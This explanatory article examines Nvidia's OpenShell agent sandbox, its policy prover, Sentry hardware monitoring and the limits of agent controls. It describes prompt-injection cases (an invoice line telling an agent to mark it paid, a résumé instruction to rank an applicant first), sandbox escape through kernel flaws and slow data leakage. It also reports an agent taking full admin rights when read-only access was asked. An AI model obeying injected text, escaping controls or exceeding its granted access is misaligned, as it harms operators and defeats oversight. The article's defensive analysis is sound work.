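To open a file, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. OpenShell uses a Linux feature called Landlock to give the kernel a list of permitted folders, and the kernel checks every file request against that list. Nvidia's *Which sandbox runtime enforces filesystem boundaries that prompt injection cannot bypass?* (2026) stresses that this check happens below the level of any prompt. A line hidden in an invoice might lead the model to request the payroll folder, but the line has no effect on the kernel's check.

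The limits also cover programs that the agent starts. If the agent writes and runs a script to search the disk for passwords, the script inherits the agent's restrictions and can search only what the agent could already read. A second Linux feature, seccomp, blocks dangerous requests to the kernel, including some that a program could use to gain administrator rights.

The operator chooses the type of sandbox. According to Nvidia's manual from June, it can be a software container, which is an isolated group of programs, or a small virtual machine. Containers share the kernel of the computer they run on, so a serious flaw in that kernel could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker would usually need a further flaw to get out of it, but it uses more memory and starts more slowly. A container might be enough for the invoice agent, while a virtual machine is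 better suited to an agent that runs code from strangers.

### How the supervisor handles a read and a write

The sandbox blocks direct connections to the outside, so the agent's requests have to pass through the supervisor. Reading invoice 1042 works as follows:

1. The agent's program sends a request for the invoice, with a meaningless placeholder where the password belongs.
2. The supervisor checks which program sent the request and where it is going.
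3. It checks the type of request. This one is a GET, which web services use for reading, and it goes to an invoice address, so the policy allows it.
4. It checks that the billing password is valid for this destination, and only then replaces the placeholder with the real password.
5. It sends the request to the billing service and passes the invoice back to the agent.

The agent can use the password without having it. If a hidden instruction led the model to send out everything it had, an attacker would receive the placeholder instead of the password. According to Nvidia's current manual, OpenShell replaces placeholders only at authorized destinations, so the placeholder would be useless elsewhere.

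Now suppose the invoice contains the line about marking it as paid, and the model generates a request to do so. The program and destination are the same as before, but this request is a PATCH, the usual type for changing a record. No rule allows it, so the supervisor refuses it without replacing the placeholder, and nothing reaches the billing service. The agent gets an error and may try another route, such as a script that sends the same request, but that request also goes through the supervisor.

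Some services make reads and writes harder to tell apart. Programs that use GraphQL, a common format for requesting data, often send both as the same type of web request to one address, so the supervisor has to examine the contents. Nvidia says the supervisor can do this for GraphQL and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The operator has to configure this inspection. If the policy allows all traffic to the billing service, the supervisor lets the write through.

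If the billing service offers read-only passwords, a careful company would use one as well, so that the write would fail even if the supervisor had a fault. OpenShell is most useful where a service issues only all-purpose passwords, or where several agents need different rights to the same account.

The supervisor has to decrypt encrypted requests to check them, and it also handles the real passwords. A fault in the supervisor would therefore be much more serious than a fault in the agent's program.

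In June, Nvidia wrote that the supervisor "runs inside every sandbox workload" and starts the agent as a restricted program, but in its October post on the reference architecture, it wrote that the supervisor runs completely separate from the sandbox. Version 0.1 introduced new forms of isolation, so the design probably changed in between. Running the supervisor separately is safer because an agent that broke through its restrictions would still have to escape the sandbox to reach the passwords. Companies that started with an early version should check which arrangement they have.

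### Local and outside models

The invoice agent's model needs the text of each invoice, so whoever runs the model receives the customers' names and debts. A company may want to keep that text on its own servers and use a stronger outside model for less sensitive work.

In early versions of OpenShell, a program in the sandbox sent its model requests to a special internal address, inference.local, and a router passed them to the model the operator had chosen. The router removed any password the program had supplied and added the real one, according to Nvidia. It denied requests in a format the chosen provider didn't support, as Nvidia's *Inference Routing* explains.

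According to Nvidia's *About Inference Routing*, from March, all sandboxes on a gateway shared one provider and one model. The router didn't choose a model by checking how sensitive the text was, so a company that wanted a local model for invoices and an outside one for marketing would have needed two gateways. A program could also bypass the special address and contact an outside model directly unless the network rules blocked it, so the operator had to set up the route and block the alternatives.

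According to Nvidia's manual for version 0.1, operators can set controls for individual sandboxes. They can give selected sandboxes access to a private model and restrict model traffic to approved destinations and programs. A company could then limit its invoice agent to a model on the company's own server and let its marketing agent use an outside model. This suits businesses better, though people still have to decide which agents handle sensitive data.

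### Managing many sandboxes

The gateway stores the policies, creates and removes sandboxes, and sends each supervisor its current rules. It can apply rules to groups of sandboxes as well as to single ones, so a company with 200 invoice agents doesn't have to edit 200 separate policies. Teams that share the same computers can have separate workspaces and permissions.

Each supervisor opens its own connection to the gateway, which makes installation easier because the gateway doesn't need access to every network where an agent runs. The gateway is the most sensitive part of the system, since anyone who controls it can rewrite every agent's policies. Agent Security Index reports that from version 0.1.6 a gateway won't start unless the operator has configured authentication. In June, Nvidia's manual still included a quick-start example without authentication, limited to connections from the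 same machine.

The supervisors also send their logs to the gateway, so a copy can survive when an operator deletes a sandbox. For the blocked invoice change, the entry would show the billing service's address, the program that made the request and the reason for the refusal. OpenShell also logs allowed actions, which matter at least as much in an investigation. If an agent that normally reads 50 invoices a day reads 40,000 one day, the policy allows every read, and only the log of allowed requests shows the change.

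Investigators also need to know which rules applied at the time. OpenShell keeps a history of policy versions, each with a hash, according to Nvidia's *Which AI agent sandbox runs fully on-premise with auditable policy-as-code* (2026). A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. An auditor can therefore confirm that the policy on file is the one OpenShell enforced. The company can run the gateway and keep the logs on its own servers, without sending the logs to Nvidia.

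### Temporary permissions

Nvidia intends an agent to get access to what it needs when it needs it. The invoice agent might need last year's payment records for a day at the end of each quarter. The operator can add that permission while the agent works and remove it afterwards, because network rules and passwords can change in a running sandbox. Giving the agent access to another folder, however, requires a new sandbox.

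Removing an agent's access takes effect quickly but not instantly. In May, Nvidia said that changes to model settings and passwords take about five seconds to reach the sandboxes by default, and a program can send hundreds of requests in that time. According to Nvidia's June manual, a supervisor that fails to get new settings keeps the last ones that worked. This lets the agent continue through a network fault, but a permission the operator has just withdrawn could remain in force until the connection returns. In an emergency, shutting down the sandbox is safer than editing its policy.

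Withdrawing access doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Payment records may remain in its working folder or in the text it sends to the model, so the operator may need to delete the sandbox and start a new one.

### How the policy prover checks a change

Somebody has to review agents' requests for more access. If 200 agents each asked for five changes a day and each review took two minutes, the reviews would take 33 hours, more than a full day's work for four people. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, argues that permission review breaks down at the scale of agents. Tired reviewers are also likely to miss combinations of rules, such as a read-only file system with a writable folder attached inside it, an example from the independent guide *Policy Prover*.

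The prover compares a policy with a ceiling, the most the organization will allow. Suppose the company's ceiling lets invoice agents send GET requests to any invoice address, but POST requests only to /invoices/search. Programs use POST to create things, but many services also use it for complicated searches.

The agent now needs to search for overdue invoices. An employee proposes a rule that allows POST requests to every address beginning with /invoices/. The employee is thinking of the search page, but the rule covers much more:

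| Request | Current policy | Proposed policy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET /invoices/1042 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| POST /invoices/search | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |
| POST /invoices/1042/refund | Denied | Allowed | Denied |

The prover turns the proposed policy and the ceiling into logical formulas. Let P(a) mean that the proposed policy allows an action a, and C(a) that the ceiling allows it. The prover then searches for any action for which

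P(a) and not C(a)

is true. The search uses Z3, a program from Microsoft Research that looks for values that satisfy a formula. Here it finds a solution, such as POST /invoices/1042/refund, and the prover returns that action as evidence. A reviewer doesn't need to understand the logic to see that an agent meant to read invoices could issue refunds.

Testing sample requests could easily miss this. Even if the last part of the address were always ten lowercase letters, there would be about 141 trillion possibilities. Z3 works with the pattern instead of trying every address. It has no list of the billing service's real addresses, so it might return POST /invoices/a, even though that address doesn't exist. The objection would still be valid, because the proposed rule permits the request and the billing company could add such an address later.

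The employee then narrows the rule to /invoices/search. This time the formula has no solution, which proves that every action the new policy allows is within the ceiling. The agent can now search invoices but still can't issue refunds.

An early version of the prover, from April 2026, ran two fixed checks: whether data could leave the sandbox, and whether an agent could write where the operator meant it only to read. A ceiling is more flexible because each organization can write its own. Nvidia presents the result of the ceiling check as evidence for the human and AI reviewers who assess the change. A company that wants a firm ceiling should automatically reject any change that fails the check, because a hurried reviewer might otherwise approve it.

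### What the proof covers

A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, so it can give more certainty than any number of tests. The assumptions here describe what the policy permits, what the ceiling permits and how the supervisor interprets a request, and the prover can't check whether they match the real system.

For example, a GET request is supposed only to read data, but the billing service's programmers might have built a GET address that cancels an invoice, which would be classed as harmless in the proof. The supervisor and the billing service might also interpret an address differently. GET /invoices/../customers/17 begins with /invoices/, but many web servers read the two dots as "go up a level" and might return a customer's record. Well-written software simplifies such addresses before checking them. If the supervisor didn't, the agent could get the record even though the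 proof was logically correct.

The ceiling can be wrong too. If the company forgets that search results include bank details, the prover will approve a policy that exposes them. A proof about permissions doesn't rule out harm from actions the policy allows, or a kernel flaw that lets an agent escape. The optional BlueField-4 and Sentry layer adds checks on separate hardware, which matter most when the software itself fails.

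Some of a sandbox's permissions may come from outside its policy file, although Nvidia says that this single file holds them all. According to Nvidia's product page, the prover includes access that service providers contribute, so connecting an agent to a service can apparently widen what the agent is allowed to do. Reviewers should therefore read the combined permissions and not just the file.

The policy language also affects what the prover can determine. If a language is too flexible, no program can compare every pair of policies, and a solver may stop without an answer. Raman (2026) explains in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an open language that AWS developed, partly because a program can always determine whether one Cedar policy permits more than another.

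AWS used this kind of reasoning before agents were common, and Watson cites its earlier work on proofs about permissions for cloud computers and storage. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent product AWS had in December 2026, which uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that break a company's rules. The approach is therefore fairly well established for cloud permissions, but much less so for agents that keep asking for new permissions.

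Raman also mentions temporal policies as a future addition. In formal logic, "temporal" usually refers to the order of events. A rule about order could let the invoice agent contact an outside website before it reads an invoice but not after. Checking each request separately cannot enforce such a rule.

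## What Nvidia's processors and security hardware add

OpenShell doesn't need special hardware, but the reference architecture runs each part of an agent's work on a different Nvidia chip. According to Gibson, Huang said in the announcement that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField".

The invoice agent's model runs on Rubin GPUs, which process the invoice text and generate a request, such as a search for overdue invoices. A Vera CPU runs the agent's sandbox, its tools and the program around the model, so it carries out the search and sends the result back to the GPUs. In an article on agent workloads, Nvidia also lists data processing and scheduling among the CPU's jobs. A BlueField-4 unit connects the Vera server to the model and runs Sentry, which checks the agent separately from OpenShell.

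The BlueField-4 and Sentry layer is optional. Without it, a company still has OpenShell's sandboxes, policies and logs, but no second check on separate hardware.

The seven racks in a DSX POD contain 252 Vera CPUs, while a separate CPU rack that Nvidia sells for agent work holds up to 256. The pod's CPUs also have to supply its GPUs with work, so an owner who wanted to run many agents there might need CPU racks as well.

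The Open Agent Safety Platform, which Nvidia (2026) launched in September, already combined OpenShell on Vera with Sentry on BlueField-4. The Berlin architecture has the same core, but it also includes the Rubin systems that run the model and extends to smaller machines such as the RTX Spark laptop. The two are best understood as names for largely the same design. Nvidia doesn't use the names consistently, and its product page still describes OpenShell as part of the Open Agent Safety Platform.

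### What Sentry can observe

OpenShell runs on the same server as the agent, so an agent that escaped its sandbox and took control of the server could switch off OpenShell's checks. BlueField-4 has its own processor cores and software, and the technology reseller WWT says that BlueField-4's security functions operate outside the server's control. An administrator password for the server does not give anyone control of Sentry.

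DOCA Tower, one of the two main components of Sentry that Nvidia (2026) describes, inspects the agent's traffic. BlueField-4 sits on the server's only path to the model, so every prompt and reply passes through it. Because Tower decrypts this traffic, it can examine the text of a prompt as well as its destination. It checks each request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source program for enforcing policies.

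DOCA Argus inspects the server's memory from BlueField-4, so there is no monitoring program on the server for an attacker to find and disable. F5, which sells traffic management and security products, says in *Secure-by-design storage for agentic AI* that Argus can reveal unexpected commands and new outbound connections. The security company Palo Alto Networks connects Argus to its own monitoring software, and says in *Reinventing Security for the Agentic NVIDIA AI Factory* that this can detect rootkits, malicious programs that hide in the kernel.

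Sentry can combine information from Tower and Argus. For example, a rule can allow a prompt through only if the agent's container still has the expected hash and contains only approved software. A tampered agent's prompt might look normal, so Tower alone could easily miss the tampering.

Some traffic doesn't pass through BlueField-4. WWT notes that InfiniBand, a fast network that some data centers use to connect racks for training, uses separate adapters. Argus can still report that InfiniBand traffic exists, but Tower can't inspect its contents. A careful operator would keep agents off that network unless they need it.

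### From a suspicious program to quarantine

Suppose a hidden line in an invoice leads the agent to write a program that exploits a flaw in the kernel. The program escapes from its container, gains administrator rights and stops OpenShell's supervisor. From Nvidia's description, Sentry would respond roughly as follows:

1. Argus finds a process in the server's memory that isn't on the approved list, with a connection to an unknown address.
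2. The agent sends its next prompt, which reaches Tower because there is no other route to the model.
3. Tower applies a rule that requires an intact container. The information from Argus shows that the container has changed, so the prompt fails the check.
4. BlueField-4 blocks the agent's traffic and quarantines the agent.
5. Sentry keeps a tamper-evident record on BlueField-4 and passes the details to the company's security software.

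Cutting off the model stops the agent from choosing its next step. But the escaped program doesn't need the model, so the quarantine also has to block the program's connection to the outside.

An agent that misuses access it already has is harder to detect. An invoice agent that suddenly reads 40,000 records instead of 50 may not start any unapproved program. Sentry looks for this kind of change with AI classifiers, which are models trained to sort text or behavior into categories. A classifier can run inline, holding each request until the check finishes, which slows the agent down. It can also run out of band on a copy of the traffic, but then the check may finish after the request has gone through.

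Classifiers also make mistakes. If 200 agents each sent 1,000 requests a day and a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would raise 200 false alarms a day. An operator would probably reserve automatic quarantine for clear violations, such as running an unapproved program, and send the classifier's warnings to a person.

Nvidia says quarantine takes milliseconds but doesn't appear to have published a test. In its technical post on the architecture, Nvidia applies the figure to violations that Sentry has detected, so the figure may exclude detection time, which could be much longer, especially if the agent stays within its permissions. Even five milliseconds is long enough to send about 6 megabytes over a 10-gigabit connection, or roughly 60,000 customer records of 100 bytes each. A good test would measure how much data leaves the server between the first forbidden action and the quarantine.

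Still, a response in five milliseconds would be faster than any human operator's, and roughly a thousand times faster than OpenShell was in May, when it took about five seconds to spread a changed password.

Nvidia also says Sentry on BlueField-4 increases agent capacity by up to 20%, presumably because it takes over security work from the server's CPU. For a 20% gain, that work must have used a sixth of the CPU's capacity (1 ÷ (1 − 1/6) = 1.2). This is plausible for a server that decrypts and inspects all its traffic, but one that inspects little would gain much less. Nvidia's announcement didn't include full baselines or test conditions for its performance figures, as 凤凰网 points out in its news report on the launch, *英伟达发布OpenShell参考架构，称可毫秒级阻止AI智能体越权* (2026).

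### How Vera compares with other processors

Most servers use x86 processors, which Intel and AMD make. Nvidia's Vera processor uses the rival Arm design and has 88 cores. Nvidia says Vera is up to twice as fast as x86 processors on important agent tasks.

*Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), written for Nvidia, compares Vera with two x86 chips in a 100-megawatt data center. Vera ran agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient x86 chip, which gives up some speed to save power. For the fastest x86 chip, Coutand compares capacity instead of speed and reports that Vera can run 1.6 times as many agents per watt.

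CoreWeave ran the tests that Nvidia featured in Berlin. Sandboxes started more than three times faster on Vera, and agent loops finished 1.8 times faster. Nvidia describes the comparison chip only as "a leading x86 CPU". CoreWeave is a major Nvidia customer and Nvidia has invested in it, so it isn't an independent tester.

Nvidia's other 1.8-times result has a named opponent. It comes from an agent benchmark in the SPEC 2026 suite, where Nvidia compared Vera with AMD's EPYC Turin, according to Futurum's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*. Several other companies have also tested Vera:

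| Who ran the test | Work measured | Compared with | Vera's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Starting sandboxes | Unnamed x86 chip | More than 3 times faster |
| CoreWeave | Completing agent loops | Unnamed x86 chip | 1.8 times faster |
| DeepInfra | Coordinating an agent's steps | AMD Turin, two generations of Intel Xeon | Up to 2.2 times faster |
| Modal | Running many sandboxed jobs at once | Intel Granite Rapids | Up to 2 times as many jobs |
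| Perplexity | Coding tasks | "Traditional CPUs" | 1.5 times faster |
| Daytona | Starting 1,000 sandboxes | Unnamed x86 chip | 10.8 seconds instead of 88.4 |
| DuckLabs | Database queries | Intel Xeon 6 | About 1.5 times faster |

The test by DeepInfra, a company that runs AI models for customers, has the clearest design. DeepInfra used 20 cores on each chip, discarded any run that used more, and chose its measure before testing Vera. But whole chips differ in core count, with up to 128 full-speed cores in Turin and 88 in Vera. If performance rose in proportion to the number of cores, Vera's 2.2-times advantage per core would shrink to about 1.5 times per chip (88 × 2.2 ÷ 128). DeepInfra also measured the per-core advantage without virtual machines, although it uses them in production to isolate customers' agents.

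Modal, which rents out sandboxes, measured how much work a busy server completes. Getting more work from each server can lower the price of each job without making any one agent faster. EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested* (2026) notes that the benchmark was internal and didn't cover live agents. Modal plans to keep its x86 servers alongside Vera, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*. This is sensible because programs built only for x86 won't run directly on an Arm chip like Vera.

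CoreWeave's third result, over 11,000 simultaneous agent environments per rack, looks more like a core count than a limit found by testing. Nvidia's rack of 256 Vera CPUs has 22,528 cores, and Nvidia says it supports more than 22,500 environments, or one per core. CoreWeave's figure is about half that, so its rack probably has 128 CPUs, with 11,264 cores, or gives each environment two cores.

A rack can hold many more agents if most of them are waiting. Daytona, another sandbox company, ran 2,000 sandboxes on one Vera CPU, nearly 23 per core. Together they finished 12.7 jobs a second, or about one job every 157 seconds per sandbox. Nvidia is contributing to Agent Substrate, a project led by Google that suspends idle agents and gives their processors to other agents. Barkley reports that Nvidia and Google are working to combine it with OpenShell.

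### Why a faster processor speeds up only part of the loop

An agent alternates between waiting for the model and waiting for its tools. Vera speeds up the tools but has little effect on how long the model takes to generate text on the GPUs.

Let f be the share of the original time that the tools take, and let s be how many times faster they run on the new processor. If the original task took 1 unit of time, the model still takes 1 − f, and the tools now take f/s. The whole task therefore speeds up by

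gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a task takes ten minutes, seven for the model and three for the tools. Doubling the speed of the tools saves a minute and a half, so the task runs only 1.18 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast CPU couldn't bring it below seven minutes. If the tools accounted for half of the ten minutes, doubling their speed would make the task run 1.33 times as fast.

If Vera runs the tools twice as fast (s = 2), a gain of 1.8 times requires the tools to take about 89% of the loop's time (f = 0.89), leaving 11% for the model. CoreWeave's loop test must therefore have included very little model time, unless Vera ran the tools much more than twice as fast. Even at three times as fast, the tools would have to take two-thirds of the time. Nvidia also reports a gain of up to 1.8 times for work that runs entirely on the CPU, such as compiling code and running Python tools,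 so CoreWeave's loop may have included no model time at all. CoreWeave could clarify this by publishing how long the model and the tools each took.

Perplexity's results fit the formula better. Nvidia reports that Perplexity's sandboxes ran up to 1.9 times faster on Vera, while its coding tasks ran 1.5 times faster. If all the tool work ran 1.9 times faster, it would have taken up about 70% of the original task time. Coding agents can spend that much of their time compiling programs and running tests. An agent that mostly writes reports would spend much less time on tools and gain less.

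Similarly, starting a sandbox in one second instead of three makes little difference when an agent works for an hour. It matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by having it attempt a huge number of tasks and reinforcing what works. Many of those tasks are short, and each may need a fresh sandbox.

Faster tools can also improve GPU use. While an agent waits for a tool, the data center has to store the agent's key-value cache. A shorter wait frees that memory sooner for other agents. The formula for a single task doesn't include this benefit.

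### What companies could use by December 2026

Nvidia made the reference architecture available on 21 October, the day of the keynote. A company still has to get the hardware and assemble the system, or find a supplier that does both. Barkley says hundreds of organizations have used OpenShell itself.

The main processors were also on the market. Vera was in full production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera CPU moves into production for agentic AI workloads*, and CoreWeave had offered Vera Rubin NVL72 racks in its cloud since the beginning of October, according to Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026). Vera was less consistently available for running agents. Modal announced plans in October to use Vera for AI sandboxes but gave no date for customer access, according to EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After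 Throughput Tests* (2026).

Nvidia named dozens of partners, whose commitments varied a great deal. The table combines details from Gibson and 凤凰网.

| Type of company | Examples | What they had done or agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Model makers | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Perplexity, Reflection | Nvidia says customers can run these companies' agents on OpenShell |
| Security firms | 1Password, Check Point, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks | Working with Nvidia on secure agents |
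| Server makers | Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro | Building systems that use the architecture |
| Operating system suppliers | Canonical, Red Hat, SUSE | Supplying Linux and Kubernetes systems that can run the architecture |
| Business software | SAP | Connecting the architecture to Joule Studio, its tool for building agents |
| Business software | ServiceNow | Released Arc, a personal agent that works within OpenShell's limits |

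ServiceNow's commitment is the most concrete, because Arc became generally available on the day of the keynote. SAP was still working on its integration. The model makers' place on the list shows only that a customer can put, say, an Anthropic agent in an OpenShell sandbox, not that Anthropic has agreed to confine its own agents that way. Nvidia said it was also working with model makers on OpenShell for advanced research, but did not say which ones.

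### The December announcement

On 1 December, at its GTC conference in Washington, Nvidia announced that ten American organizations had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. Nvidia used weaker terms for most partners in October, but "adopted" could still mean anything from a trial to company-wide daily use.

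Nvidia also introduced the Vera RTX PRO Server, which Cisco, Dell, HPE and Lenovo will offer. Nvidia says the server runs some agent tools up to 200 times faster than servers with only x86 CPUs. These tools use CUDA-X, Nvidia's software libraries for GPUs, so most of the gain probably comes from adding GPUs rather than from the Vera CPU. If such tools took 30% of a task's time, making them 200 times faster would speed up the whole task by only about 1.43 times, according to the formula for the agent loop.

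In the announcement most relevant to Sentry, Nvidia said that six security companies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare, ran security models up to 20 times faster on Groq 3 LPX, its platform for running AI models quickly. Faster classifiers would make inline checks more practical. Cutting the time per check from 200 milliseconds to 10 would reduce the delay added to a 500-request task from 100 seconds to 5.

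## What the agent controls can and cannot prevent

OpenShell and Sentry limit what an agent can reach. This protects well against some harms, but an agent can still do damage with access it is supposed to have.

### Which harms the controls address

The controls are most effective at preventing forbidden access. OpenShell blocks the invoice agent's requests for the payroll file, for a service the policy doesn't list, or for a password the agent isn't allowed to use.

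Harm that an agent causes while acting within its permissions is much harder to prevent. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, and the agent confuses two firms with similar names and sends €8,000 to the wrong one. The program, the destination and the type of request all match the policy, so the payment goes through. At 200 payments a day and one error in every 2,000, this would happen about every ten days. Sentry's classifiers look for unusual behavior, but one wrong payment among 200 looks ordinary. The company would have to limit the loss by other means, such as a spending cap at the bank or a second signature for new recipients.

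Even an agent with read-only access can cause harm. Rules about file and network access can't stop it from misreading a contract, or stop a manager from dropping a good supplier because of its summary.

OpenShell limits the effect of misleading instructions in documents but doesn't stop the model from following them. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a résumé for a hiring agent to rank the applicant first. The model might follow it, and the agent needs permission to edit the shortlist, so the applicant could move to the top. But the instruction can't give the agent access to salary records if the policy excludes them.

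NemoClaw is Nvidia's package for running an agent called OpenClaw in OpenShell. The security firm Lasso showed that hidden instructions could still cause harm inside NemoClaw, and Nvidia replied that the sandbox had behaved as configured, according to the bdtechtalks article *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*. Both claims can be true, because a sandbox can correctly enforce a policy that allows harmful actions.

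An agent that can read private data and contact the outside world may be able to leak some of that data, even under strict network rules. According to dsebastien's notes on OpenShell, this was the main objection when developers discussed OpenShell in October on Hacker News, a technology forum. One commenter who runs similar controls admitted that a misled agent could still leak data slowly.

Another commenter proposed that no single agent should combine untrusted text, private data and network access. A company can follow this rule by splitting a job among several agents, but they might still pass the data to each other. According to a commenter who relayed Nvidia's answer from the conference, OpenShell also monitors the combined permissions of all the agents.

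### Flaws and wrong settings

The controls also have to work as intended. In August 2026, Nvidia disclosed a flaw in OpenShell that could let an attacker escape the sandbox. The flaw has a severity score of 9.9 out of 10 and affects versions up to 0.0.33, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026). In its *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), Canada's Cyber Centre advised users to install any necessary updates.

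This flaw doesn't affect the current version, but software this new probably has others. In *Nvidia built the AI factory*, Kerravala (2026) notes that the security firm Wiz disclosed a critical flaw in a different Nvidia container tool in 2025. Nvidia's code runs beneath nearly every AI workload, so Kerravala considers such a flaw a risk for the whole industry. Flaws like these are the best reason for Sentry to have separate hardware.

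A wrong setting can be as dangerous as faulty code. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported that a misconfigured test environment had left its models connected to real outside systems. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. This supports the use of external limits, but those limits depend heavily on correct setup.

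### Why policies are hard to write

An operator has to write most of a policy before anyone knows which steps the agent will take, so a tight policy will block some useful work. The sandbox in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has this problem. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

Operators can avoid this work with a loose policy, but it protects little. Suppose a company wants its coding agent to run one Python test. The easiest rule allows every Python program, and a Python program can delete files or send data almost anywhere. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing certain commands. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command.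 A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

A broad rule about programs is less dangerous in OpenShell, because a Python program still can't go beyond the permitted folders and services. But the operator has to decide which folders and services the job requires, and that can be hard when the agent's job is varied. A research agent, for instance, might need a website that the operator didn't anticipate.

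### What happens when people approve requests

Several studies from 2026 suggest that people stop paying attention to an agent's permission requests, so these requests may not make up for an imperfect policy. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those who answered the questions on permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

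Developers who carefully review an agent's code can still approve its actions without much scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey can't show why, but perhaps the heaviest users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

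*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effect on the files clear, so careful reading might not have helped. Some reports had both problems.

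Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people miss a dangerous request, which self-reports and incident reports can't show. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Overall, 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

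Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. But that is less likely to explain the decline within a session, since they had equally little at stake throughout.

Rules that users write themselves don't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action, and another decided only on those that a model had flagged. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories of action, such as spending money and deleting things.

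| How people controlled the agent | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time | Approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 32% |
| Decided on flagged actions | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 39% |
| Wrote rules first | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 61% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. They may have felt that the rules already protected them.

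The experiment has some weaknesses. A session took about 11 minutes, and nobody spent real money. Yan also added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between the rules group and the first group was still statistically reliable, but the difference between the rules group and the group with flagged actions was not.

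OpenShell avoids part of this problem because a company can have security staff write the policy. The problem returns if those staff add a rule whenever an agent hits a limit. One Hacker News commenter asked where a person would see and approve such a change. A company could keep the number of decisions manageable by reviewing changes in batches, after the policy prover has checked them.

A sandbox can also make people less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment. That is sensible if the isolation works, but *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that automatic approval inside a sandbox is safe only when the sandbox is configured correctly.

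### The case for limits outside the agent

Supporters value OpenShell mainly because its rules don't rely on the model's judgment. In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) argues that an agent can reason its way around safeguards that run in its own process, and that hidden instructions or compromised software can disable them. Ashley thinks companies should require every supplier of agent software to enforce rules outside the agent. Ashley's employer, the research firm Futurum, does paid work for many technology companies, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

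External rules also let a company keep the same limits when it changes models. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both run in OpenShell without modification, so a company could replace one with the other and keep most of its policy. Ashley points out that if companies adopted OpenShell as their standard, Nvidia would control the boundary around its customers' AI models.

The main technical alternative is a classifier like the one in auto mode, which estimates whether an action is harmful or goes beyond the user's request, so it can catch some harms that a fixed rule would allow. In one case, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A policy that let the agent assign roles might well have allowed it.

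Unlike a fixed rule, a classifier can miss an action it is supposed to block, and auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. For an agent that handles payments, the best arrangement is probably a fixed rule that limits the agent to the payment service, a classifier that looks for odd payments, and a person who approves the largest ones. That person would get few enough requests to read each one.

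### Open standard or hardware sales

Critics ask whether Nvidia is building an open standard or a way to sell hardware. Controlplane Labs' *Open Source, Closed Rack*, written when Nvidia still ran the project alone, concedes that OpenShell needs no Nvidia hardware and that anyone may fork the code. It objects that Nvidia would decide what the software supports and outside contributors would be improving a product that Nvidia steers.

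Cumulus Linux, an operating system for network switches, ran on 134 switch models with chips from several manufacturers when Nvidia bought the company behind it in 2020. Nvidia promised to keep it open, but according to Controlplane Labs, version 4.4 dropped support for every switch chip except Nvidia's. Users found alternatives instead of maintaining the old version themselves, which suggests that the legal right to copy code is weak protection when nobody has time to maintain it.

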